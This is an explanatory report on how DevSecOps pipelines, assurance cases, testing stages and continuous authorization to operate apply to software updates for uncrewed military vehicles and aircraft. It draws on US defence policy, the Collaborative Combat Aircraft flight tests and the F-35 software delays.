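# Assurance and Trust Frameworks for DevSecOps in Autonomous Military Systems

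## What DevSecOps, autonomy, assurance and trust mean

DevSecOps is a software practice that joins development, security and operations in one automated, repeating cycle. Teams release small changes every few days or weeks instead of one large version every year or two, and automated tools test each change before it reaches users. The practice developed around websites and business software. Armed forces now apply it to autonomous systems, meaning machines that choose and carry out actions in the physical world without continuous human control. These systems are uncrewed vehicles, vessels and aircraft, some of them armed.

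Faulty software updates can do more harm in autonomous military systems. When an update breaks a website, engineers can restore the previous version within minutes. A faulty update to an uncrewed aircraft can crash it or change what it attacks, and restoring the old version cannot undo a crash or an attack. In a small civil example from 2 April 2024, a British operator was flying an uncrewed aircraft at White Waltham airfield in Berkshire to validate an update to its flight-control software. According to the accident summary republished by CHIRP, a British safety-reporting programme, the aircraft climbed, veered left and descended into two empty parked light aircraft. The operator's own investigation traced the loss of control to the software.

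Two years later, a YFQ-42A, a combat drone that General Atomics builds to fly alongside crewed US Air Force aircraft, crashed in the California desert. Ryan, in *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program*, dates the crash to 6 April 2026, shortly after takeoff. A review by the Air Force and the company blamed an autopilot miscalculation of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash*, and flights resumed about six weeks later with new software. The company president attributed the fault to a newly designed autopilot, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, so a routine update does not appear to have caused the crash. The fix was an update, though, and someone had to decide that it was good enough to fly.

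An autopilot only keeps the aircraft under control. Separate mission autonomy software determines what the aircraft does, and mistakes in that software are more serious when the aircraft carries a weapon. In *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*, Singsit (2026) reports that a YFQ-42 drone launched an air-to-air missile in a US Air Force test.

### How the practice reached weapons

For decades military programs built software in sequence. Officials wrote all the requirements, engineers designed and coded to them, and testers saw the product near the end. Engineers call this the waterfall model because work flows one way. An error in the requirements could stay hidden for years, until the last stage.

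Agile methods, which spread after 2001, broke the work into short rounds that each end with working software for users to try. That left a gap between programmers, who now finished quickly, and the operations staff who had to install and run the result. DevOps closed the gap from about 2009 by giving both groups the same tools and automating the handover. Security reviewers still came last, and DevSecOps moved their checks into the same automated sequence. The Department of Defense's *DoD Enterprise DevSecOps Reference Design* makes the case in those terms: older practice could not keep up with the speed of operations, and security was "often an afterthought". (The department has also styled itself the Department of War since September 2025.)

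American policy followed in steps. Congress provided for pilot programs in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2018, and the Software Engineering Institute's *DoD Software Acquisition Reform* (2021) says those pilots effectively influenced the later rules. In 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory panel, published *Software Is Never Done*, which the Department of Defense's *The State of DevSecOps* (2025) calls a critical trigger. The rules took effect on 2 October 2020 as the department's Instruction 5000.87, *Operation of the Software Acquisition Pathway* (2020). An acquisition pathway is a set of procedures for buying something, and this one exempts software from the department's usual requirements process. Programs on it must use modern iterative methods, and the instruction gives DevSecOps as its example of a modern technique. Within a year of first committing funds,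 programs must show that the software is viable for operational use, and they must then deliver new capability at least once a year.

The instruction covers weapons through a separate path for embedded software, which runs inside a weapon system or other military hardware. On that path, the yearly rule applies to operational use only after the host system has gained operational acceptance. Until then, programs must deliver software at least yearly to an environment that resembles the operational one. The host system may follow a different acquisition pathway with its own timetable. The regulatory minimum for a fielded weapon is therefore one update a year, far less frequent than every few days or weeks, and each program decides how much more often to deliver.

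AFCEA's *DoD Reaffirms Software Acquisition Pathway Use* reports that a 2025 memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the pathway the preferred route for software in both business and weapon programs. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since 8 September 2026, extends that preference to all of the department's software acquisition. The 2020 rules still apply, and Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* lists no revision of them.

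DevSecOps has official standing, but it is much less certain how well it works for autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense interviewed more than 75 leaders and practitioners for *The State of DevSecOps* and found faster deployment and better security in what it called "pockets of excellence". The office that sponsored the study also promotes DevSecOps, and one stated aim of the study was to celebrate successes. Its summary names two piloted aircraft, the F-16 and the F-35, as beneficiaries.

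### The cycle, the pipeline and its gates

An invented case helps to show the cycle at work. Suppose that soldiers complain about an uncrewed supply vehicle that keeps braking for tall grass. The Department of Defense's *Software Developmental Test and Evaluation in DevSecOps Guidebook* (2025) divides the work into ten phases:

| Phase | What happens to the tall-grass fix |
|---|---|
| Plan | The team and its users put the complaint on the schedule |
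| Develop | Engineers change the obstacle-detection code |
| Build | Automated tools assemble the software and store it under version control |
| Test | Testers gather data on whether the new version is ready |
| Release | The team packages it as a finished product |
| Deliver | The package moves from the development environment to the production environment |
| Deploy | Technicians install it on the vehicles |
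| Operate | Soldiers use the vehicles on missions |
| Monitor | Tools check that the software runs correctly |
| Feedback | Reports from the field go back into planning |

Despite the name of the fourth phase, testing goes on throughout the cycle.

The pipeline is the automated sequence that carries a change along this route. In the first half, called continuous integration, developers frequently merge small changes into a shared code base, and the pipeline builds and tests each one. Many of the tests are regression tests, which check whether a change has broken something that worked before. For the tall-grass fix, an obvious regression test would check whether the vehicle still brakes for a person. The second half, continuous delivery, automatically sends finished software to where it is needed, such as simulators, government testers and possibly operators.

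The "D" in CI/CD stands for "delivery" in the test guidebook and "deployment" in *Accelerated Mission Software*. Under continuous delivery, software arrives ready to install and a person can still decide when to install it. Continuous deployment, in the usual commercial sense, installs it as soon as it passes the automated tests. The difference matters much more for a vehicle that may be in the middle of a mission than for a website.

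Control gates separate the phases, and a change must meet set criteria to pass each one. Under the guidebook, developers can decide for themselves whether a build goes forward to testing. The product owner, who represents the users' priorities, can decide whether a tested version becomes a release and whether it goes onto the platforms. On riskier programs, senior officials may make those later decisions instead. Government testers help write the criteria for the early gates and run tests to inform decisions at the later ones.

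*Accelerated Mission Software* seems to take the opposite position. In it, the Department of War instructs teams to treat testing, security scanning and even deployment as "continuous activities, not final gates". The two positions are compatible if tools check the criteria on every change and a named person keeps the power to refuse, but not if the phrase comes to mean that nobody in particular decides.

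Few programs build a pipeline from scratch. A software factory provides a ready-made one, along with the people and procedures to run it for a particular community of users. The Department of Defense (2025) says these factories emerged in 2021 and 2022, and it counted more than 50 by March 2025.

### Autonomy and artificial intelligence

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) distinguishes "autonomous" from "AI-enabled", terms that people often use interchangeably. Autonomy means that someone has delegated a task to a machine, and artificial intelligence is one way to carry out the task. The guidebook gives the example of a driverless ground vehicle. Machine learning, in which software derives its behaviour from data, might interpret the camera images, while the route planner might follow rules that programmers wrote by hand.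 The vehicle could still be autonomous without any machine learning. A program that recommends targets to a commander may use a great deal of AI, but it takes no physical action and falls outside the guidebook's scope.

The distinction affects what testers measure. They can measure an image classifier's error rate before anyone has chosen a vehicle for it, but they need to test an autonomous system in its mission, with its hardware and human partners, because a vehicle with a good classifier can still brake too late.

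Autonomy also varies from task to task within one machine. The guidebook's vehicle drives itself on clear roads, but when it meets a construction crew it pulls over and calls a remote operator, so tests have to cover the handover too. For weapons, Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous systems by who selects the targets. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, while a semi-autonomous one engages only the targets or target groups that an operator has selected. An update to mission autonomy software could in principle move a system from one category to the other with no change to its hardware.

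### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system. It depends on training, experience and temperament, so two operators can trust the same vehicle to very different degrees. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, and testers can measure it more objectively than trust. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook puts effective performance first among the qualities that make a system trustworthy, and also includes safety, security and reliability. Under the guidebook, people must also be able to understand the system and take control when something fails, and the system must report problems it cannot handle.

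Frequent updates can create a gap between assurance and trust. An operator who has used one release for three months will tend to trust the next one as much, although it may behave differently in the same situations where the operator learned to trust the first. The goal is calibrated trust, which matches what the system can do. Operators who trust a system too little leave a capable machine unused, while those who trust it too much send it into conditions that nobody has tested.

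### Assurance: claim, argument and evidence

Assurance supplies the reasons for relying on a system. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), published by the Pentagon's AI office, defines it as "grounds for sufficient confidence" that an AI system will achieve its intended outcomes "without introducing unacceptable risks", within its defined scope and throughout its lifecycle. The defined scope is the tasks, places and conditions that the assurance covers. The paper uses the term "AI system" broadly enough to include a vehicle that runs on hand-written rules.

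The definition depends mostly on the words "sufficient" and "unacceptable", and the paper deliberately sets no threshold for either. Each program has to agree with its stakeholders on how much confidence is enough. Kapusta and colleagues also distinguish assurance from being assured. A system is assured only when the relevant stakeholders have that confidence and have accepted the case for it, so good evidence that nobody has reviewed is not enough.

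The assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a stated claim about the system is true. If the supply vehicle's tall-grass fix is in release 4.2, the *claim* might be that this release stops the vehicle before it hits a person on an unpaved track, in daylight, at up to 20 kilometres an hour. The *evidence* might be brake tests, in which the vehicle stopped within 6 metres from that speed, and 60 trial runs in which it detected a dummy in the grass from at least 15 metres away. The *argument*, which connects the evidence to the claim, might be that detection at 15 metres leaves 9 metres to spare and that the trial tracks resemble those in the defined scope. A reviewer could accept every measurement and still reject the argument, perhaps because the dummies all stood still, whereas people can step out suddenly.

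Reviewers expect such a case to cover both verification, which checks that engineers built the software to its specification, and validation, which checks that the result is fit for use. If the specification for release 4.2 requires the vehicle to ignore vegetation up to 80 centimetres high, and it does so every time, the release passes verification. But a soldier crouching behind the grass may show that the specification was wrong, in which case the release fails validation. The assurance process that Kapusta and colleagues propose requires both checks after each improvement. Automated pipelines are better at verification, because a tool can compare behaviour with a written rule but cannot determine whether the rule was sensible.

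### Three questions for each release

Suppose that release 4.3 replaces the vehicle's image-processing code with a faster version. An assurance framework then has to answer three questions.

A DevSecOps pipeline can list every altered line of code, but that list does not show how the system will behave differently in the field. For weapons, Directive 3000.09 requires testing after each change to confirm that critical safety features have not degraded and to identify any new operating states. A new or revised state may need its own tests, and a change in how the system moves between states may need a new operational test of the whole system. The Department of Defense recommends the same principles for autonomous systems without weapons.

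When the software changes, the team has to decide which earlier evidence still holds. The brake tests for 4.2 probably do, as long as the brakes, tyres and load are the same. The 60 detection runs do not carry over as easily, because they used the old image code. Either the team repeats them or somebody argues convincingly that the new code detects objects at least as well. Repeating every test for every release would defeat the purpose of a fast cycle, and Instruction 5000.87 encourages programs to reuse results as much as they can. Kapusta and colleagues require reassessment at regular intervals and after "major system changes", but they leave each program to decide what counts as major. That decision matters a great deal, because a one-line edit can change a vehicle's behaviour more than tidying a thousand lines.

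*Who accepts the remaining risk?* Risk here combines the severity of a mishap with its probability, and some always remains. Different officials usually accept different parts of it. An authorization to operate, for example, is an official's formal acceptance of cybersecurity risk and does not cover whether the vehicle brakes in time. Kapusta and colleagues describe how this division can fail. A security team tests a robot's software for familiar weaknesses, and a safety board confirms that its mechanical parts are reliable. Neither checks whether a misleading pattern in front of the camera could make the robot move dangerously, so both approve it without anyone knowingly accepting that risk.

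## How a software change reaches an autonomous vehicle or aircraft

Suppose release 4.4 gives the uncrewed supply vehicle a new route planner, the part of the mission autonomy software that chooses a path across the ground ahead. Developers must build the planner for a small onboard computer, test it on simulated ground, connect it to real electronics and drive it on a stand-in vehicle before installing it on the real one. Somebody must then get it to vehicles that may have no network connection.

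### Building and simulating the planner

The change enters the pipeline as a commit, a set of edits that an engineer records in the shared code base. The pipeline compiles the code for office servers, where most simulation runs, and again for the vehicle's embedded computer, which has a different processor and much less memory. This produces an installable image for each hardware configuration in the fleet. Embedded builds often fail because a software library does not exist for the vehicle's processor or because the image no longer fits in the memory of the oldest vehicles. In *Embedded DevOps*, a review of 20 academic and industrial sources, Katapara and Sharma (2025) found that embedded teams depend heavily on compilers, simulators and debuggers from particular hardware vendors. Cloud developers mostly share one standard set of tools.

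The simplest test of the new planner, called open-loop testing, replays recorded sensor data and compares the planner's choices with those of the old one. The recording doesn't change in response to these choices, so if the new planner turns left where the old one turned right, the data still shows the right-hand track. A closed-loop test calculates how each command would affect the vehicle and gives the planner the resulting sensor readings, so its later decisions depend on its earlier ones. *Towards Continuous Integration and Continuous Delivery in the Automotive Industry* (2016) explains that this requires extremely complex mathematical models of the whole environment.

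Each closed-loop testing stage is named for what engineers test inside the loop. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2021) lists model, software and hardware as the usual ones. In model-in-the-loop testing, engineers simulate the planning method before they write the production code. This might show that the planner keeps switching between two equally good routes, but it can't reveal programming errors in the production code. Software-in-the-loop testing runs that code on an ordinary computer against a simulated vehicle. The inputs are the code and a library of scenarios, and the outputs are the chosen routes, the near misses and a comparison with release 4.3.

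The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook describes using high-performance computers to test autonomy in trillions of simulated scenarios, faster than real time. A single vehicle would need about 1.9 million years to complete a trillion one-minute drives. But some autonomy software works properly only at normal speed, and the department warns that speeding up the simulation can make its results less realistic. It also notes that popular simulation engines handle rotation differently, which makes them harder to combine.

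Simulated tests can also be flaky: the same test can pass on one run and fail on the next with no change to the code. *SensoDat* (2024), which presents a dataset of simulated self-driving tests, reports that uncrewed aircraft behave differently in simulation than in the real world, and also from one simulation to another. A flaky failure stops the build even when the fault is in the test itself. Engineers under pressure may rerun a failed test until it passes, and so miss real faults that appear only sometimes.

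### Putting real electronics in the loop

A route planner can fail by producing correct routes too late. Suppose it must produce a new route every 100 milliseconds. It takes 20 milliseconds on an office server, but sometimes takes 140 on the vehicle's own computer, which also has to process camera images. To find this problem, processor-in-the-loop testing runs the software on the vehicle's actual type of computer, with its real memory and network, against a simulation that keeps real time.

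Hardware-in-the-loop testing adds more of the vehicle, such as its radios and motor controllers, on a laboratory bench. Engineers load the installable image and measure timing and communication with real equipment. Benches are expensive, so companies group them into shared test farms, and some tests need a bench with a particular configuration. The 2016 automotive paper adds that a continuous pipeline has to replace the expert with automated rules. For the route planner, someone would have to define in advance what counts as a bad route.

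Test benches slow a pipeline down. If a full set of bench tests takes six hours and the fleet has three hardware configurations, a single adaptable bench needs 18 hours for one pass. Engineers who merge 20 changes a day cannot test each one this way. They can run quick simulations on every commit and save the bench for a nightly run, but then any of the day's 20 changes could have caused an overnight failure.

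*Continuous Integration and Delivery Practices for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zampetti, Tamburri and colleagues, 2022) reports that developers need a mixture of continuous and periodic builds. It draws on interviews with practitioners at ten organisations in eight fields, including aerospace, cars and railways, and a later survey of 55 other developers. It also reports that simulators and hardware benches behave differently. When a test passes on one and fails on the other, the team needs people who understand both the hardware and the software to work out which result to believe.

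### Surrogates and live trials

Engineers can install the planner on a surrogate platform, a cheaper or better-understood machine, before they risk the real vehicle. The surrogate exposes the software to real dust, slopes and sensor noise, and a crash costs less. For aircraft, the Department of Defense suggests starting with a simulated physics model and then moving to a small uncrewed aircraft such as the RQ-23A TigerShark. It suggests next using a complex surrogate, such as the X-62A, a modified F-16 that has flown under software control, before moving to the final platform.

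The US Air Force has used the MQ-20 Avenger, an older uncrewed jet, in this role. According to FlightGlobal's *F-22 successfully controls uncrewed MQ-20 in demonstration flight*, an F-22 pilot used a tablet to direct an MQ-20 over Nevada in October 2025. The flight tested the radio link and the pilot's controls while the aircraft that would eventually use them was still in early testing. The F-22 also needed new software, which ran on an onboard computer designed to accept programs from outside companies.

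Results from a surrogate vehicle may not apply to the real one. A smaller vehicle turns more tightly and stops sooner than the loaded truck it represents, and it may not have room for the truck's final computer. The team can adjust for differences it has measured, but it needs live trials on the real vehicle to find the rest.

Live trials usually begin on a closed track, where testers control what the vehicle meets, and end in realistic exercises with soldiers. In between, testers can place a real vehicle among simulated threats. Each trial produces accurate evidence about very few situations, so the Department of Defense recommends using large batches of simulations to choose the trials. A test adds little information if the planner is certain to pass or fail it, so expensive track time should go to cases where the outcome is in doubt.

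### Delivery, rollout and rollback

Once officials approve release 4.4, the pipeline packages the images with installation instructions and a digital signature, which lets the vehicle detect tampering. Programs commonly develop software on unclassified computers and use it on classified ones. In its guidebook on testing in DevSecOps, the Department of Defense says that software must be able to move to the classified side with minimal effort and that classified information must never move back by accident. An update could carry malware from the development environment to the classified side. Preventing accidental release of classified information also slows the return of data, because someone has to check a classified vehicle's logs before developers can use them on unclassified computers.

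Some vehicles have only a weak data link. A 2-gigabyte image would take more than 17 hours to send over a 256-kilobit-per-second satellite connection, even without interruptions. Developers can instead send just the parts that changed, or a technician can bring the whole package on approved storage media. The package then has to contain every component, because the installer cannot download a missing one. Common failures include losing power partway through installation, using the wrong image for the vehicle's hardware, and keeping poor records of which vehicles received the update.

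A staged rollout limits the damage from faults that testing missed. The unit might install release 4.4 on three of its 60 vehicles and wait two weeks before it updates more. This works only if those three do the fleet's usual work on its usual terrain. Running two releases at once also creates a problem that websites rarely have, since vehicles with different planners may meet on a narrow track, and each planner may predict that the other vehicle will give way.

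During the rollout, developers rely on telemetry, the data that vehicles record or transmit about their own operation. A vehicle that must avoid radio transmissions stores its logs until it returns, and logs may be lost if the enemy destroys a vehicle. The Department of Defense considers monitoring after fielding necessary because complete testing beforehand is often impossible and many serious failures are very rare. Yet Katapara and Sharma found that embedded teams seldom connect such monitoring to their delivery pipelines.

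If the planner performs badly, the unit can roll back to release 4.3. The DevSecOps test guidebook describes keeping the previous working version beside the current one for this purpose. On a parked vehicle, a technician can switch between them in minutes if the older software still works with everything else. It might not if, for example, release 4.4 converted the stored maps to a format that 4.3 cannot read. Rolling back could also reopen a security hole that 4.4 had closed.

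### How this differs from cloud software

| | Cloud software | Autonomous vehicle or aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlines | A late response usually annoys a user | A late steering command can cause a collision |
| Test equipment | Developers rent more servers when they need them | Teams queue for a few benches and prototypes |
| Connection | Servers are normally online | Platforms may be out of contact or avoid transmitting |
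| Configurations | Operators can keep servers nearly identical | Fleets mix generations of computers, sensors and payloads |
| Restart | Another server takes over while one restarts | Flight controls must keep working until the aircraft lands |

The last of these is easier for a ground vehicle because it can often stop, although stopping on a railway crossing or under fire is unsafe. An aircraft needs either a backup that can take control at once or software that lets the mission programs restart while the flight controls keep running.

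*Adopting Microservices and DevOps in the Cyber-Physical Systems Domain* (2022) reviewed 146 studies of systems that join software to physical equipment and counted 490 mentions of 46 challenges. Real-time processing had 31 mentions and limited hardware had 29, the second and third highest totals. Adapting existing processes and attitudes to DevOps had only six. These counts measure how often the studies mention a challenge, so a problem that stops a project outright could still appear only once.

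### The second loop, for learned models

The software that recognises rocks and people in the vehicle's camera images probably uses machine learning. To improve it, a team goes through a separate loop:

1. Vehicles collect images, ideally including the situations that confused them. A recorder that saves only the moments before hard braking will miss a person whom the vehicle never noticed.
2. People or automated tools label the images to show what each one contains. Labellers may disagree about a half-hidden figure in tall grass, and the model learns from whatever they decide.
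3. Engineers train a new model on part of the data and use another part, the validation set, to adjust its settings.
4. Evaluators measure its performance on a test set that the engineers kept out of training. If frames from one drive end up in both sets, the score will look better than it should.
5. The approved model goes into a software release, and vehicles start collecting data on its mistakes.

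This loop joins the code loop at the build. The pipeline should treat the trained model as a component with its own version number, linked to the data and training code that produced it. The model then goes through the same benches, surrogates and live trials as the rest of the release, because a more accurate model may also be slower.

A change in one loop can cause problems in the other. Release 4.3 replaced the image-processing code, and if the new code altered the brightness of the images, the unchanged model could recognise fewer people. A new model that reports more uncertain obstacles could also make the old planner stop the vehicle constantly. The team therefore has to test the combination of code and model that it will field, and keep enough records to rebuild it.

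The two loops also run at different speeds. An engineer can correct a line of planning code in an afternoon, but a team may have to wait until winter to collect pictures of snow. *The DevSafeOps Dilemma* (Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel et al., 2025), a review of DevOps in automated driving, explains that the world is too varied for any fixed dataset to cover and that conditions drift away from those in training. It concludes that learned software needs a close and rapid connection between development and operation. For a military vehicle, the weak communication links and classification rules that slow telemetry also hinder that connection.

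### Keeping mission software apart from flight controls

Code isolation is meant to let teams update software quickly, without having to re-examine the evidence for the brakes every time they change the planner. Engineers put critical software, such as flight controls, in one compartment and less critical task software in another, so that a failure in the second does not spread to the first. They might use separate computers, or give each program a protected area of memory and a fixed share of processor time. The Department of Defense also recommends separate development environments. It advises thorough tests for changes to critical modules and allows lighter tests for the rest, which it expects to be the majority.

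Isolation needs a clear interface between the compartments. On an aircraft, the mission software might request a heading, speed and altitude, and the flight controls would move the control surfaces to achieve them. When a government or industry group publishes the interface, another company can write software for the mission side. US law requires this modular open approach for major defence programs.

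The benefit depends on correctly identifying which software is noncritical. Isolation can stop a faulty route planner from corrupting the brake controller, but the planner can still send a valid command to drive into a river. Unless some trusted part of the vehicle can reject that command, the planner is critical too and needs the heavier tests.

### The Air Force's reference architecture

The US Air Force has built its Collaborative Combat Aircraft program around this separation. The program includes two uncrewed jets, the YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A. Its Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA) is a government-owned framework, which Edwards (2026) describes in *Air Force Integrates A-GRA Across Multiple CCA Platforms* as a universal standard for mission autonomy. A-GRA is meant to avoid "vendor lock", in which only an aircraft's manufacturer can supply its software.

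In February 2026 the Air Force announced that it had used A-GRA to integrate outside companies' mission software on both aircraft. Air Force Times reported that the YFQ-42A had flown with Collins Aerospace's software and had followed commands from an operator on the ground for more than four hours. The YFQ-44A received Shield AI's software. Edwards reports that flight tests had begun with both companies' software, but an Anduril executive said at the time that his company looked forward to flying Shield AI's "very soon". Anduril was in the better position to know, so integration had probably succeeded on both aircraft, but only the YFQ-42A had flown with the new software.

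That is useful evidence that the interface works, because software from a company that did not build the aircraft could send commands through it and the flight controls could carry them out. However, the announcement paired each aircraft with a different software supplier. A stricter test of portability would move the same software from one aircraft to the other and compare its performance. Even a successful move would show only that the software could operate the second aircraft, because software tuned for one jet's turning performance, sensors and fuel consumption could follow every rule of the interface and still make poor decisions in another.

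The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook describes a more general danger in modular systems called hidden coupling. Components that look independent can affect each other in unintended ways, and the resulting failures may spread and be difficult to trace. Suppose the supply vehicle's new planner sometimes keeps the shared processor busy and delays obstacle detection by half a second. At 20 kilometres an hour, the vehicle travels another 2.8 metres before it starts to brake, which uses up nearly a third of the 9-metre margin in the assurance case for release 4.2. Nobody has changed the image code or the brakes, and every message between the modules still has the correct format.

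Mission software and flight controls can also be physically coupled. When mission software releases a missile, the aircraft's weight and balance change, and the flight controls have to respond correctly. An autopilot error caused the YFQ-42A's crash, and the autopilot is on the side of the interface that portability tests don't cover. Testers therefore have to fly the mission software, flight software and aircraft together, and the guidebook cautions that even integration tests may not reveal how components will behave together in operation.

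### Flight tests up to December 2026

The Air Force planned to evaluate the new jets through tests by the manufacturers, independent evaluation at Edwards Air Force Base and operational assessment by an experimental unit at Nellis, according to Aerotech News' *Collaborative Combat Aircraft, YFQ-42A takes to the air for flight testing* (2025). The YFQ-42A began flight tests in August 2025 and the YFQ-44A in October. *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the Air Force awarded production contracts for both in June 2026, before either had fired a missile.

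Weapons testing followed the same progression from simulated to real as the route planner. The YFQ-44A first carried inert weapons so that engineers could check its handling, according to DVIDS's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026). The team then tested the data link between aircraft and weapon, using a simulated environment to confirm that the aircraft executed operators' commands precisely. In July the aircraft fired an AIM-120 missile at a digital target. The Air Force says that a human operator makes every decision to release a weapon. A general involved in the program said that the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence autonomously within limits that the pilot sets. A software update could therefore still affect what happens after the human decision.

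In October an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A in flight, a year after the demonstration with the surrogate MQ-20. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the pilot gave high-level instructions, which the drone's software interpreted to perform manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The Air Force did not disclose the manoeuvres or whose autonomy software the drone used, according to *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* (Singsit, 2026). Outsiders therefore cannot count the flight as further evidence that autonomy software is portable.

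The YFQ-42A fired its own AIM-120 in November, also after a series of flights with inert weapons. Singsit reported that both aircraft would join the Emerald Flag exercise in December, where the Air Force could operate them alongside its existing fleet. One aircraft went from first flight to missile launch in about 15 months and the other in about nine. These development times are impressive, but they do not measure how long a software change takes to reach either aircraft or how often an update breaks something that worked.

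### What reviews found about speed and safety

Developers of automated cars face the same conflict, which researchers have studied more openly there. Safety standards call for analysis and evidence that take time, while DevOps encourages rapid change. Nouri and colleagues, from two Swedish universities and Volvo Cars, searched four academic databases for research on the problem. They sorted the challenges into 11 clusters and matched them with proposed solutions, but concluded that several problems remain open. They propose treating safety as a precondition and working as quickly as it allows, since DevOps doesn't require a particular speed. In a thesis on the same subject, Nouri accepts that the necessary safety work may slow updates and proposes faster ways to do some of it, including safety analysis and writing requirements.

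A premature release can cause delay as well as harm, as one of the review's examples shows. A robotaxi severely injured a pedestrian even though its sensors had detected both her and the vehicle beside it. Investigators found no hardware or software failure, so the software might well have passed tests that only compared it with its specification. California immediately suspended the operator's permits.

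Katapara and Sharma found that embedded teams had made reasonable progress with continuous integration, but few had achieved continuous delivery. Access to hardware was the largest obstacle. Difficult wireless updates, limited rollback and compliance work also held teams back, and most pipelines lacked software signing or secure delivery. The evidence is thinner than one would expect from 20 sources, because the list mixes field studies with teaching projects and vendors' white papers and appears to count at least two works twice. The finding about hardware is better supported because it agrees with what practitioners told Zampetti and colleagues.

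All of this research concerns what teams find difficult. None of it compares accident rates under fast and slow release schedules, so it cannot show whether frequent updates make vehicles safer overall. A faster pipeline can deliver both safety fixes and new faults sooner.

### The F-35's missed schedule

The F-35 shows how far frequent software delivery can fall short, even on a combat aircraft with a pilot aboard. The Department of Defense's 2025 study of DevSecOps lists the F-35 as a beneficiary, but government testers and auditors have been much less positive. The program had planned to deliver new software about every six months, but around 2020 the Pentagon's operational test office reported that the program could not keep to that schedule. Changes meant to add features or correct faults often made the software less stable and damaged other functions, which regression tests should catch.

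The next upgrade, Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3), replaced the aircraft's main processor, memory and cockpit display. Engineers had to make new software work on new hardware, and both ran late. In July 2023 the department stopped accepting jets with TR-3, and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, had to park finished aircraft. Deliveries resumed a year later with interim software that was suitable for training but not for combat.

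The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) that all 110 aircraft delivered in 2024 were late, by an average of 238 days, up from 61 days in 2023. TR-3 supports a wider modernisation effort, Block 4, which the auditors found was at least five years behind its original schedule and more than $6 billion over its original cost.

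Hardware problems, including a late processor, caused part of the delay, so the F-35 is an imperfect test of DevSecOps. But the test office found in its annual report for fiscal year 2024 that the program had not improved its ability to develop and test software on time. The office expected dedicated operational testing of TR-3 in mid-to-late fiscal year 2026, about two years after the military began accepting aircraft with TR-3.

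## Security evidence and continuous permission to operate

Before a US military system operates, a senior official called the authorizing official must formally accept its cybersecurity risk by signing an authorization to operate (ATO). A release that passes every technical test can still wait months for this signature, so programs that want to release every few weeks need a faster process. The Department of Defense's solution is to have the pipeline produce security evidence continuously, so that officials can monitor the risk instead of reviewing it every few years.

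### What an ATO certifies

The procedure for obtaining an ATO is called the Risk Management Framework. A team defines which hardware, software and connections the decision will cover. It estimates how much harm a breach could do and selects security controls to match, such as encrypted radio links, login records and limits on who can install software. Assessors check whether the controls work and list the gaps, and the authorizing official decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The permission usually lasts up to three years.

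An ATO for the uncrewed supply vehicle therefore certifies that an official has seen evidence about one configuration at one time and accepted the risk of attack, but the software may still have security holes.

Frequent releases fit badly into this procedure. If an assessment takes three months and the team finishes a release every two weeks, six more releases will be ready before the official approves the first. The team can combine them into one large change, which brings back the waterfall model, or call each one too minor to review, in which case the approved documents gradually stop describing the vehicle accurately. The Department of Defense's *Continuous Authorization To Operate (cATO)* (2022), a memo to its senior leaders, also notes that programs concentrated on obtaining the ATO and did too little monitoring afterwards. An official who signed in January might therefore know little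 about the risk in June.

### Three conditions for a continuous ATO

A system must already hold an ordinary ATO to receive a continuous ATO (cATO), which has no expiry date and lasts as long as the program can show its security status in real time. The authorizing official cannot grant a cATO alone and must take the request, with evidence, to the department's chief information security officer. The department can revoke a cATO, for example after a security incident caused by carelessness, and the system can then fall back on its ordinary ATO.

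The first condition is continuous monitoring of every security control, through a dashboard that the authorizing official can see. Software can check at each startup that the vehicle runs only signed programs, but a person has to check that technicians lock up their storage media, so the Department of Defense allows manual checks to be less frequent. If a vehicle is out of radio contact for a week, the status the official sees is a week old.

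The second condition, active cyber defence, means responding to attacks in real time or close to it. The department says that scanning and patching are not enough. Specialist teams called cybersecurity service providers do much of this work. Edwards (2026), in *DOW CIO Issues Memo on Cybersecurity Service Provider Certification Requirements*, reports that these teams have up to 72 hours to triage an incident and 24 hours to report it to US Cyber Command. Those are maximums, but an attacker could drive an uncrewed vehicle a long way in 72 hours.

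Automated responses are faster but can create new dangers. The Department of Defense's *DevSecOps Continuous Authority to Operate Evaluation Criteria* describes automation that kills "bad containers", packaged programs that seem compromised. This is routine on a server, but on a moving vehicle the container might hold the route planner, so engineers have to decide in advance which defensive actions are safe while the vehicle is moving.

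The third condition is a secure pipeline that follows a design the department has approved. Applicants need a current ATO with no findings rated "high" or "very high". Every year, qualified outsiders must try to break into both the development and operational environments. Assessors also examine the team's training and procedures.

Authorization is more complicated for weapons because a software factory and the system that runs its software can have separate ATOs. The Department of Defense distinguishes this arrangement from a factory that runs its own software. Its example is the Forge, a Navy software factory whose products run on ships that each have their own ATO. The two sides need agreements for delivering software to the ship and returning results to the factory. A vehicle program is in the same position. Its factory might hold a cATO, but that saves little time if the official responsible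 for the vehicle still reviews each release from the beginning.

### Evidence about the code and its components

Suppose release 4.5 of the supply vehicle's software updates an open-source library that reads map files. The release also lets vehicles send each other map corrections by radio.

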